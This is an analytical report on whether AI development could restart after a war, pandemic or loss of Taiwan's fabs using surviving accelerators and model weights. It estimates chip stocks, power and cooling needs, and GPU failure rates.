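# Surviving AI chips and model weights as the means of resuming AI development after a catastrophe

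## What would it mean to restart AI from surviving chips and weights?

Modern AI systems depend on a kind of chip that only a handful of factories can make, most of them in Taiwan. A nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a war over Taiwan could stop production for years. The world would then have to rely on the chips it already had, the trained models stored on its disks, and the papers and code that explain how engineers built them. Restarting AI from what survives means using only these leftovers to run AI systems again and perhaps to build better ones. If that is possible, influence over AI might pass from the companies that make chips to whoever has working ones.

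### What AI development runs on

An accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of AI, which consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. Because they differ a lot in speed, analysts often count capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that came out in 2022, compared by peak 8-bit operations per second. (An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers of eight binary digits, which is coarse but good enough for much AI work.)

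The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has the most advanced chip factories, called fabs. The 2026 essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* describes how few suppliers these fabs depend on. They print circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, using optics from the German company Zeiss. TSMC also relies on knowledge that no single employee has. The essay proposes that governments deliberately dismantle this supply chain, but a war could break it at the same points.

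A model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the file for download (open weights), while others keep it on their own servers and those of their hosting providers (closed weights). Training produces or changes the weights by feeding the model huge amounts of text or other material and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question, and leaves the weights unchanged.

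Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation:

total FLOP = accelerators × peak operations per second × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. As an illustration, 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of that rate for 100 days would perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Half as many chips would need 200 days. Within limits, then, fewer chips can do the same computation by running longer. This is the main reason to think that a damaged stock could still do serious work, and it makes the chips' lifespan about as important as their number.

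AI companies don't normally work with a fixed stock of chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how a leading AI lab speeds up, treats compute (chips, data centres and electricity) as the lab's main input and assumes that installed compute keeps growing whatever the lab does. At full speed, the lab in the model puts half of its compute into capabilities research and 5 percent into safety, so its chips are used for much more than one big training run. In June 2026 C.C. Wei, chief executive of the chipmaker TSMC, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). That shortage suggests that nobody has a large reserve of spare accelerators.

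Suppose, again for illustration, that the stock of accelerators doubles every year until chipmaking stops, and that nobody retires old chips. Half of all accelerators are then less than a year old when production ends, which helps anyone trying to keep them running. But three years later, even if no chips have failed, the world has at most an eighth of the capacity it would otherwise have had.

### The claim and where it can break

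The idea that AI could restart from leftovers, and that the people who have them would then lead, is really a chain of claims:

1. Enough accelerators survive, and someone can power and cool them.
2. They keep working for long enough to matter.
3. The weights survive, along with the software that runs them.
4. The know-how survives. Part of it is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing and that documents do not fully convey.
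5. The surviving stock is large enough for frontier work, meaning work at or beyond the level of the best existing models.
6. New fabs take years to build, so nobody can simply buy replacements.
7. Therefore the holders of surviving hardware lead AI development.

A holder, here, is whoever has physical control of working accelerators, whether or not they own them in law.

Each of the first six premises can fail while the others hold. A data centre can survive a war undamaged but have no power because the grid is down. A company can have plenty of chips but no one left who knows how to rescue a failing training run. The best weights can survive on a disk in a country without accelerators. Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion does not automatically follow, because a government could seize the chips, or their holders might need the chipmaker's spare parts and engineers.

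Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises can easily underestimate the chance of a restart. At 80 percent each, the product is about 26 percent. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay that used this method to forecast AI progress, names two ways it can mislead. A forecaster can overlook parallel routes to the same result, or use the probability of a step on its own instead of its probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. Both mistakes would make the estimate too low here, because an open model may do if a closed one is gone, and a region that keeps its electricity has probably kept many of its engineers too.

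Writers on AI risk already disagree about premise 5, although they are asking how to stop dangerous AI, not how to restart AI after a catastrophe. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) raises the possibility that the hardware needed for dangerous AI does not exist yet. In that case, halting chip production might delay such AI by decades, even if nobody controlled the chips already in use. Survivors of a catastrophe would face the same limit, because they could run the models they had but could not develop AI much further with the remaining chips. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* expresses nearly the opposite worry, that as more advanced chips accumulate and open-weight models improve, it becomes harder to rule out that someone is building a dangerously powerful system with the compute that remains.

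The two positions are closer than they look, because the first is stated only as a possibility. Much depends on algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same result from fewer operations. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could raise the ceiling by continuing to find such methods, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that unmonitored compute would then be a risk. The "decades" figure also becomes weaker over time, because it dates from July 2025 and the chips made since then have added to the stock.

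### Three cases and four levels

How many of the premises are in danger depends on the catastrophe. In the chip-supply case, the world loses its fabs but keeps its data centres. *TSMC Risk*, from the technology business newsletter Stratechery, points out that Chinese missiles could destroy AI's physical base in Taiwan without an invasion. American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that Beijing may therefore see an attack as a way to level the field.

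*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists many ways the fabs could stop without being destroyed: TSMC's staff could refuse to work for an occupier, neon gas or tool parts could fail to arrive, or someone could remotely disable the software that the machines need. The chip-supply case is probably a very deep cut in the flow of new chips rather than a complete end to it, because Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants outside Taiwan could keep producing. However, the essay predicted that they would have no spare capacity and would need years to take over the designs.

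A pandemic leaves the hardware intact, but people and supplies run short. The same essay lists recession, less investment in fabs, lockdowns, closed borders, the deaths of key researchers and lower productivity among the rest as ways a severe pandemic could delay AI. These affect whether anyone is there to replace a failed pump or power supply. The essay puts the yearly risk of a pandemic like the 1918 influenza at about 1 percent, or 18 percent over twenty years. But it gives natural pandemics only a 5 percent chance of delaying transformative AI beyond 2043, and engineered ones another 5 percent.

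A nuclear war would harm hardware, the power grid and people together. Data centres are easy targets because their electricity and cooling needs make them hard to hide. Those outside the blast zones may be little better off. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post about a world war in the middle of the AI race, imagines the United States and China wrecking each other's power grids with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and expects long delays to AI on both sides. This is one reader's speculation, but the mechanism is plausible because an accelerator is useless without power.

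The three cases differ in the usable share, the fraction of the stock that is undamaged, powered, cooled and staffed after the catastrophe. It could be close to 100 percent at first in the chip-supply case. It could be very small in a nuclear war, and in a pandemic it would depend mostly on staffing.

"Resuming AI development" is also a loose phrase, and it covers at least four different achievements:

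1. Running existing models. This takes weights, software and comparatively few accelerators. A single server with eight of them is enough for many open-weight models.
2. Adapting existing models by further training, for example to a local language or to the facts of the world after the catastrophe. This usually takes a small fraction of the compute that went into the original.
3. Training a new model as strong as the best before the catastrophe. The old weights are no longer essential, but the builders need data, know-how and thousands of accelerators for months.
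4. Going beyond that model. On top of a large training run, this takes research, with many experiments that fail.

A hospital with one server and a downloaded model can run that model on the day its power returns, even if too few chips survive worldwide for frontier work. Training a new frontier model depends on both the number of surviving chips and the know-how to use them. Arguments about who would lead are mostly about who could match or surpass the old models. If nobody can train new models, the leader may be whoever can run the best surviving model for the most people.

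### How far the comparison with seed holds

One can think of the surviving chips and weights as seed stock, the grain a farmer sets aside to replant after a failed harvest. Luisa Rodriguez, who in 2019 and 2020 drafted a study of recovery after the collapse of civilisation, notes that survivors who had lost agriculture altogether could look for old crop varieties in seed vaults. In her account, they could also use some leftover goods, such as screws and vehicles, and learn from others, such as engines and generators.

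Weights fit the comparison with seed well, and they have one advantage over it. Each copy of a weights file is exact, costs no more than the disk that stores it, and can be copied again. As long as one good copy exists, only a lack of access to it can make weights scarce.

The comparison with seed grain doesn't fit accelerators. Grain yields both food and next year's seed, whereas an accelerator yields only work, and no number of them can produce another without a fab. If a holder starts with N working accelerators and a fraction *a* of those still working fails for good each year, N(1 − *a*)^t remain after t years, and their total lifetime work is N/*a* accelerator-years. At an illustrative attrition rate of 10 percent, half the chips are gone in under seven years, and the total equals ten years' work by the original stock. Because that total is finite, using the chips for one purpose leaves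 less time for others.

This limits the kinds of catastrophe for which the question makes sense. Rodriguez remarks that physical infrastructure would only just be starting to decay a century after a collapse. But at a failure rate of 10 percent a year, about three accelerators in 100,000 would still work by then, though chips in storage might do better. The draft's best-case guess for returning to modern technology from the level of hunter-gatherers is 100 to 3,700 years. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably quite wrong, but even the bottom of that range is far too long for chips in daily use. After a collapse that deep, people would study an old accelerator rather than use it to resume AI. Surviving hardware matters for resuming AI when a catastrophe destroys the fabs but leaves much of industrial society intact.

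Surviving chips cannot make more chips. They could contribute to their replacement in only one way, by running models that help engineers rebuild a fab, though somebody would still have to do the construction.

### Who has asked the question

No full study of restarting AI from surviving chips and weights seems to exist, and few writers have come close to the subject. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from figures on chip stocks, hardware failures, training runs and factory construction that people collected for other purposes. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* estimates a 40 percent chance of severe war by 2042 in a world on course for transformative AI, and a 75 percent chance that such a war would delay that AI past 2042, for a combined 30 percent chance of derailment by war. These are subjective guesses from 2023 about the length of a delay, and the essay advises readers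 who expect transformative AI within five or ten years to cut them substantially. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* considers who would be ahead if Taiwan came under Chinese control, and one reply suggests that the loss of Taiwan's chips could leave the United States and China with roughly equal compute. Rodriguez's draft examines recovery from leftovers in detail, but it deals with things like fertiliser, tools and books.

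## How many accelerators exist, and how many would stay usable?

Nobody has counted the world's accelerators, because chipmakers rarely publish how many they sell. The best figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that estimates sales from revenue, prices, company statements and analysts' reports. It covers the five largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from these chips and has disclosed some shipments, and least reliable for Amazon. For a single type of chip, the true number could easily be a third lower or 50% higher than the central estimate.

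### The size and age of the stock

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e. Four months later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the amount sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. The most recent growth rate is from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), which reports that ordinary compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same year.

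If the stock kept growing at that rate from 20 million at the end of 2025, it passed 40 million H100e around the end of September 2026. Quarterly sales of new capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Adding up sales at that pace gives a similar total of about 42 million by the end of September. Forty million is an extrapolation, but it is a reasonable round number for autumn 2026. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* also predicted 40 million H100e available in 2026, up from 18 million in 2025.

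Most of the stock is very new because it has grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled during 2025, which implies about 7 million H100e at the start of that year. If it has since reached 40 million, more than 80 percent of it is less than two years old and about half was sold in 2026. The stock was similarly new a year earlier. The quarterly sales table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* adds up to about 18 million H100e by late 2025, 91 percent of which was sold in 2024 and 2025.

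The same rows add up to about 21 million physical chips. That is more than the number of H100-equivalents (H100e) because many chips, such as Google's older TPUs and the weakened H20 that Nvidia designed for China, are slower than an H100. Nvidia's B200 and B300 each count for about 2.5 H100e. Losing a million chips could therefore mean losing 150,000 or 2.5 million H100e, depending on the type of chip.

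### Where the chips are and who owns them

Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and includes chips made in China. On a stock of 40 million H100e, those shares come to about 29 million in the United States, 4 million in China and 7 million everywhere else.

The Chinese figure is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Customs records can place such chips in the wrong country. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This smuggling doesn't change the world total much, because the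 chips were sold openly before they were smuggled.

Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI calculates from its ownership data that the biggest data-centre operators, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total. The companies that build the best-known models mostly rent their compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that they owned very little of it. The five largest model developers together used around 6 million H100e, less than a third of all that had been sold.

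An owner's nationality doesn't reliably indicate where its chips are, because American hyperscalers often build abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track physical location. Location would matter first after a catastrophe, because a company in California could do little with a data centre in Malaysia if the cables and flights between them had stopped. Whether the legal owner kept control would affect who leads more than what survives.

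### How much sits in single places

The largest data centres have grown as fast as the total stock of AI chips. In September 2024 the largest site, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, had 100,000 H100e. By May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus site, with 760,000. Epoch AI expected another Memphis site, Colossus 2, to reach 1.1 million in July. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described Colossus 2 as the largest in the world. A big Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had only 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

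Even a site that large holds less than 3 percent of 40 million H100e. If the six biggest sites on the list all kept to their building schedules, together they would have held about 5.6 million H100e by mid-November, or roughly an eighth of the stock. In early 2026, all the large sites that Epoch AI tracks together held a minority of the world's AI compute.

If a war destroyed every tracked site, and those sites still held a minority of the world's AI compute, more than half of it would survive at untracked sites. With a total stock of 40 million H100e, that would be over 20 million, about as much as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. A few events could do great harm to particular companies, but destroying data centres is an inefficient way to eliminate the whole stock.

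The remaining half would be much less convenient, though. A cluster of 500 chips could run models, but training a large one would be awkward because it requires many chips with very fast links between them. Survivors might have to gather the chips in one place before training.

### What the count leaves out

These totals leave out several groups of chips, the biggest of which is probably consumer hardware. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's data centre products but not its gaming GPUs or the chips it sells for self-driving cars. Homes and offices contain a great many gaming GPUs, and many of these can run small open models. They have little memory and slow connections to each other, so they add much more to the world's ability to run models than to its ability to train them. They are also the most widely scattered hardware, which would help them survive a nuclear war.

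The published total also leaves out chips from smaller designers and the chipmakers' unsold inventory. Both omissions make it too low.

Two other choices make the estimate too high. One is that Epoch does not subtract retired chips. This matters very little now, because chips sold before 2024 amount to only about 1.6 million H100e in the quarterly table. Removing all of them would shrink a stock of 40 million by 4 percent.

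The delay between sale and use matters far more. A chip counts as sold when the chipmaker delivers it, often to a company that assembles servers, and the server may then wait weeks or months for a finished building. Epoch AI calculates that at the end of 2025, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running if the delay was three months, but only 12 million if it was six. At the current growth rate and with the same delays, 25 to 31 million of 40 million H100e would be running in autumn 2026.

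Between a fifth and two fifths of existing accelerators are probably idle on an ordinary day. If chipmaking stopped suddenly, the world's working compute could keep growing for several months as engineers installed chips that had already been made.

### Destroyed chips and stranded chips

A catastrophe can take an accelerator out of use by destroying it, through blast, fire, flooding or an electrical surge. It can also leave the chip intact and useless, because there is no electricity, no way to remove the heat or nobody to run the site. Such a chip is stranded. The difference matters because a stranded chip can come back into use and a destroyed one can't. The usable share is then:

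usable share = intact fraction × fraction of intact chips with power, cooling and staff

Sites that lose power also tend to lose cooling and staff, so estimating the three separately and multiplying them would make the second fraction too low. Pumps stop when the grid fails, and technicians leave a town without water. If half the sites lost power, half lost cooling and half lost their staff, multiplying would leave an eighth of the chips in use, but half would still be running if the same sites lost all three. The true figure is probably closer to half. Multiplying separate premises underestimates the chance of a restart for the same reason.

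Stranded chips can also be moved. Nvidia sells its B200 generation in racks of 72 chips that weigh about 1.4 tonnes each, so 42,000 chips would weigh around 800 tonnes and fill about forty lorries. Moving them is not a large job in a country with working roads. Installing them is harder, because someone has to provide transformers, heavy cabling, pumps and pipes in a building that can take the weight. Those parts would be scarce everywhere after a war.

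### What 100 megawatts can run

Electricity is the easiest constraint to quantify. Every accelerator has a rated power, which is roughly the most it can draw continuously. According to Epoch AI, a facility needs about twice the combined rated power of its accelerators, because servers, network equipment and cooling also use electricity. A surviving supply of 100 MW can therefore power chips with a combined rating of about 50 MW.

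For the H100, rated at 700 watts, the sum is:

50,000,000 W ÷ 700 W ≈ 71,000 chips

The answer for other chips depends on their power and speed. The figures below come from the sales table in Epoch AI's work on capacity growth.

| Chip | Rated power | H100e per chip | Chips on 100 MW | H100e on 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 0.32 | 125,000 | 39,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 W | 0.67 | 100,000 | 67,000 |
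| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1.0 | 71,000 | 71,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 W | 2.5 | 36,000 | 90,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 W | 2.5 | 42,000 | 105,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 380 W | 0.93 | 132,000 | 122,000 |

For a modern mix of chips, 90,000 H100e per 100 MW is a fair middle value. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 is about 92,000 H100e per 100 MW, but Epoch calculated the number of chips from the power, so this is a weaker check than an independent count would be. Epoch AI also estimates that the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 700,000 H100e on 1.1 gigawatts. That is 64,000 per 100 MW, close to the value expected from the table for a site with mostly Trainium2 chips.

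One hundred megawatts, a small fraction of the output of one large power station, could run nearly as much compute as the largest AI data centre in the world had in September 2024.

Running the whole stock of 40 million H100e would take about 44 gigawatts, at 900 H100e per megawatt. About 32 of those gigawatts would be needed in the United States, which generates roughly 500 gigawatts on average. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a much lower figure of "over 10 gigawatts" for the January stock, but that probably covers only the chips and not the buildings around them.

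When power is scarce, the number of chips that survived may hardly matter:

running H100e = the smaller of (intact H100e) and (900 × megawatts available)

A region with one gigawatt to spare for AI could run about 900,000 H100e, whether 5 million survived there or 20 million. The extra chips would still have some value, because their holders could run the most efficient chips and keep the rest as spares. They could also run more chips at lower speed, since an accelerator usually does more work per unit of energy when it isn't running at full speed. These measures would raise the 900,000 figure somewhat, but not tenfold.

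The rule assumes that somebody is willing to allocate the electricity to AI. 100 MW is enough for about 80,000 average American homes, based on Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI's supply with household demand. A government rationing electricity would also have to consider hospitals, water pumps and cold stores. It might well approve a few megawatts for running existing models but refuse a hundred for training new ones.

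### Generators, water and crews

Data centres have backup generators, which are meant to cover outages of hours or days. A diesel generator gets roughly 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, so a 100 MW site would burn about 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 litres a day, which is around twenty road tankers. The New Carlisle site at its full 1.1 gigawatts would need over two hundred tankers a day. No plausible emergency fuel plan includes deliveries on this scale, so a long grid failure would leave nearly all the large sites without power.

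Some data centres have their own gas turbines, which would help if the grid failed and gas supplies continued. But many pipeline compressors run on electricity, and gas fields need staff and parts. Chips near a hydroelectric dam or a nuclear power station might be more likely to keep their power, provided that operators could isolate the plant from the failed grid and keep it stable. This is one reason why it may be more practical to move chips to a working power station than to restore power to the data centres that house them.

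Small installations are much easier to keep running. A server with eight H100s needs about 11 kilowatts by the same doubling rule. A generator can supply that with less than 70 litres of diesel a day, and a farm-sized solar array with batteries could supply it without diesel. Running existing models, the lowest level of resumption, could therefore continue almost anywhere after the loss of the grid.

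Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat. Some sites remove it by evaporating water. Evaporating a litre removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a 100 MW site cooled only by evaporation would use about 42 litres a second, or 3.6 million litres a day, roughly what 12,000 Americans use at home. If the town's water supply failed, the site would have to shut down or cut its load within hours. Other sites circulate the same liquid in a closed loop and blow air over radiators. They need little new water, but their fans use more electricity. Both kinds of site are easier to cool in cold weather, and on hot days the closed-loop sites may have to run fewer chips.

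A large data centre needs few people compared with a factory of the same cost, but it needs them around the clock. Covering one post all week takes between four and five full-time workers, so a site with twenty essential posts would employ about ninety people. If a third of them died or stayed at home, the rest could cover every post by working about 56 hours a week, at least for a while. If two thirds were missing, the rest would have to work more than 110 hours a week, and the site would have to close sections or shut down. On these illustrative numbers, a site could absorb a moderate shortage of staff but would fail quite abruptly if the shortage grew.

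The shortage may also be in skills that are hard to teach quickly. An intelligent volunteer can learn to swap a failed server in a day, but learning to repair a high-voltage transformer or a large chiller takes longer, and the people who can do it often work for outside contractors who serve many sites.

### Blast, fire and electromagnetic pulse

A data centre is an ordinary industrial building full of delicate equipment, so anything that wrecked nearby warehouses would wreck it too. A fire could ruin chips that had survived a blast, and smoke and sprinkler water can corrode electronics even in rooms that never burned.

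How many chips a nuclear war destroyed in this way would depend on what the attackers aimed at. Some of the largest sites are near small towns, where land and power are cheap, and others are on the edges of big cities. Attacks on cities alone would miss many of the sites near small towns, while attacks on power stations would leave chips across whole regions intact but without electricity. The radius of a given level of blast rises with the cube root of the yield, so a weapon eight times as powerful reaches only twice as far and devastates only four times the area. Chips spread over hundreds of places in dozens of countries are therefore difficult to blow up, and much easier to cut off from electricity.

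An electromagnetic pulse is one thing that could cut off the accelerators' electricity. When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the atmosphere, it causes little or no blast at ground level, but it sends a burst of radio energy over a huge area. The first part of the pulse is extremely short and can burn out electronics connected to cables. A slower part, which lasts for minutes, drives currents through long power lines and can overheat the transformers at their ends.

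Experts disagree about how much damage an electromagnetic pulse would do to the power grid. The US EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study the threat, warned in 2008 that a single attack could black out much of the country for months or longer, partly because large transformers take so long to replace. The Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, concluded in 2019 that a pulse could black out a region of several states but probably wouldn't destroy large numbers of transformers. Damage to control equipment could still slow the recovery. The two bodies assumed different pulse strengths, which partly explains why they disagree.

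For AI, the disagreement matters mostly because it affects how long the chips would be without grid power. Many data centres outside the blast zones could have it back within days or weeks if EPRI is right, but if the Commission is right, the society that wants to use the chips could collapse before power returns. The forum reader who imagined the United States and China ruining each other's grids was assuming something close to the Commission's view.

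Neither study settles whether the accelerators would survive. Both came out before the H100 existed, so they could not have tested the kind of server that now makes up most of the stock. Metal racks and buildings give some shielding. Power cables and copper links pick up the pulse, but glass-fibre network cables do not. Chips in storage, with nothing plugged into them, would probably be safest, so uninstalled hardware could be a useful reserve.

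### The usable share in each case

In the chip-supply case, the data centres and their grids keep working, so nearly every installed chip stays in use at first. The usable share of all chips sold starts lower, at around 80 percent, because chips take time to install. That share could rise for a few months as more chips are installed, depending on where the uninstalled ones were. Epoch counts some chips as sold while they are still with server assemblers, and several of the largest assemblers are Taiwanese. If the cause was a war over Taiwan, any hardware still on the island might be lost or stuck there.

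A regional war elsewhere would affect much less of the stock. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the growth of compute, though it could slow the building of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The region had little computing capacity to lose by then. Stargate UAE, the biggest Gulf project on Epoch AI's list, had no working capacity in late 2025 and was due to have 250,000 H100e by December 2026, well under 1 percent of the world total. It was planned to reach 2 million by the start of 2028, so a later war there could destroy much more capacity.

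A pandemic would leave the chips undamaged, so the loss of running capacity would depend on how far the shortage of workers spread. Data centres kept running through the lockdowns of 2020, but Covid-19 killed only a small fraction of working-age people and left the grid intact. A disease that kept a third of the workforce at home might reduce running capacity by only a tenth if operators gave priority to power stations and data centres. If the shortage brought down the grid, the losses would be closer to those of a nuclear war, but the equipment would be intact and operators could restart the chips as workers returned.

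Nuclear war has the widest range of outcomes, and much of that range depends on geography. If every chip in the United States and China became unusable, the other 18 percent of the stock, about 7 million H100e, would be in countries that might not have been hit. That is more than the five largest model developers were using in December 2025. One site in Malaysia, DayOne Nusajaya, had 280,000 H100e in January 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. These countries would lose trade, imported fuel and contact with the chips' owners, so they might run only half of their chips.

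The table applies some made-up but plausible values to a stock of 40 million H100e. They are illustrative assumptions and not forecasts.

| Case | Intact | Running, of the intact | Usable share | H100e running | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs lost, data centres untouched | 97% | 80% | 78% | 31 million | 34 GW |
| Pandemic, grid holds | 100% | 72% | 72% | 29 million | 32 GW |
| Pandemic, grid fails in many places | 100% | 30% | 30% | 12 million | 13 GW |
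| Nuclear war, United States and China dark | 70% | 13% | 9% | 3.6 million | 4 GW |
| Nuclear war, most of the world's grids down | 60% | 1% | 0.6% | 240,000 | 0.3 GW |

The intact column varies less than twofold from top to bottom, while the number of running chips varies more than a hundredfold. Better estimates of blast damage would therefore improve the forecast less than better estimates of how quickly regional grids would recover and who would get the power.

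The last row is the most pessimistic and the least certain, because 1 percent is a guess at what people could keep running with dams, isolated power stations and generators. But 240,000 H100e is more than any single data centre had in February 2025. The chips would at first be scattered over many countries, in groups too small for a big training run. To use them as one machine, somebody would have to find around 270 MW of dependable power in one place and bring the chips there while they still worked.

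## How long would the surviving accelerators keep working?

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts range from one or two years to more than eight, and much of the disagreement comes from mixing up three lifespans. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks for good. Its economic life ends when the owner could earn more by giving its space and electricity to a newer chip. Its frontier life ends when developers stop using that type of chip for the largest training runs. If fabs stopped making chips, physical life would matter far more than the other two.

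### Why old chips retire early today

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains how a chip can become worthless while it still works. A data centre has a limited power supply, and each new generation of chips does more computing per watt. At some point the electricity for an old chip costs more than its output is worth, and the owner replaces it. The hourly rent for an H100 fell from a peak of over $8 to about $2.10 in December 2025.

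This argument depends on newer chips continuing to arrive. Without them, nothing would push the H100 out, and its rent would probably rise.

How long a chip is used to train frontier models also depends on the supply of new chips. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. For the five retired designs since Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. The sample is small, but the median is a reasonable measure of how quickly developers move on to better hardware. If there were no better hardware, they would have to keep using the chips they had.

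Some AI chips last much longer than three years. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip from 2020. These are company statements, not failure counts, so they don't show how many chips last that long. The often-repeated claim that AI chips physically last "three years at the most" has a weak basis. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to an anonymous investor's post quoting an anonymous Google architect, apparently from a paid interview.

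### Titan, the best-documented case

The best public data on GPU failures come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs from 2012 to 2019. Researchers still use these data because they have nothing newer on that scale. For example, *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) used Titan's records to test a new method of predicting GPU failures.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed in its Titan supercomputer before 2016, including early replacements. Of these, 4,220 (22 percent) had failed by the end of Titan's service life of nearly seven years. The sign of failure was an uncorrectable memory error in 3,093 cases and a lost connection to the rest of the computer in the other 1,127. Failures peaked at around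 3.5 years.

The 22 percent figure underestimates seven-year losses because Oak Ridge removed thousands of GPUs before they could fail. If the average GPU in the group served 5.5 years, which is a guess, the failure rate was about 4 percent a year.

That average combines very different failure rates. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the machine at first had about one GPU failure a week, or 0.3 percent of its GPUs a year. Failures began to rise in 2015 and peaked at an average of 12 GPUs a day, equivalent to 23 percent a year.

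The cause was a resistor on the circuit board, not the GPU chip itself. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the manufacturer had used a type without protection against sulphur. Silver sulphide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit. Nvidia had stopped making the K20X by then, but Oak Ridge replaced 9,500 GPUs by July 2017, partly with newly manufactured ones. Survivors of a catastrophe that destroyed the fabs could not have new GPUs made.

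Most of today's accelerators are too new to have shown a defect that takes three or four years to appear. A few designs also make up most of the stock, so one bad component could disable millions of accelerators at about the same time. A technician can in principle replace a resistor, though. Oak Ridge swapped whole modules because the part was hard to repair, but people with no spare modules would have a much stronger reason to try.

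Cooling also made a large difference. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom. By Goedecke's reading of the survival curves, over 90 percent of the GPUs nearest the cold air in the lowest and coolest section were still working after six years, compared with just over 60 percent of those at the top of that section. These figures imply annual losses of less than 2 percent and about 8 percent, respectively.

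### Failure rates in newer clusters

There is plenty of data on errors in newer clusters but little on permanent losses. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 855 days of logs from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. On its A40s and A100s, the average time between errors was over 30 times longer for memory than for the rest of the GPU. This comparison leaves out one very common kind of memory error, because a single defective GPU produced 99 percent of those. The least reliable part was a small processor that helps to manage the chip, and its errors usually required a reset or a reboot.

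The result for memory may not apply to newer chips. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in training, cites a study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on H100s as on A100s, possibly because the H100s had more memory. An ordinary workshop cannot replace failing memory in an H100, because it is sealed in the same package as the processor.

Cui and colleagues also simulated larger systems and projected that operators would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover failures. Those spares cover for machines that are temporarily out of service, so a holder would also need replacements for machines that fail permanently.

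Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a figure for the H100. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days on 16,384 chips. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory caused 72:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9% a year

The rate of permanent loss was probably lower, since an interruption doesn't always mean a broken chip. *Leto* cites reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. If those shares applied to Meta's GPU faults, restarting would leave between 2.5 and 7 percent of the GPUs faulty each year, and some of those would need only a reset.

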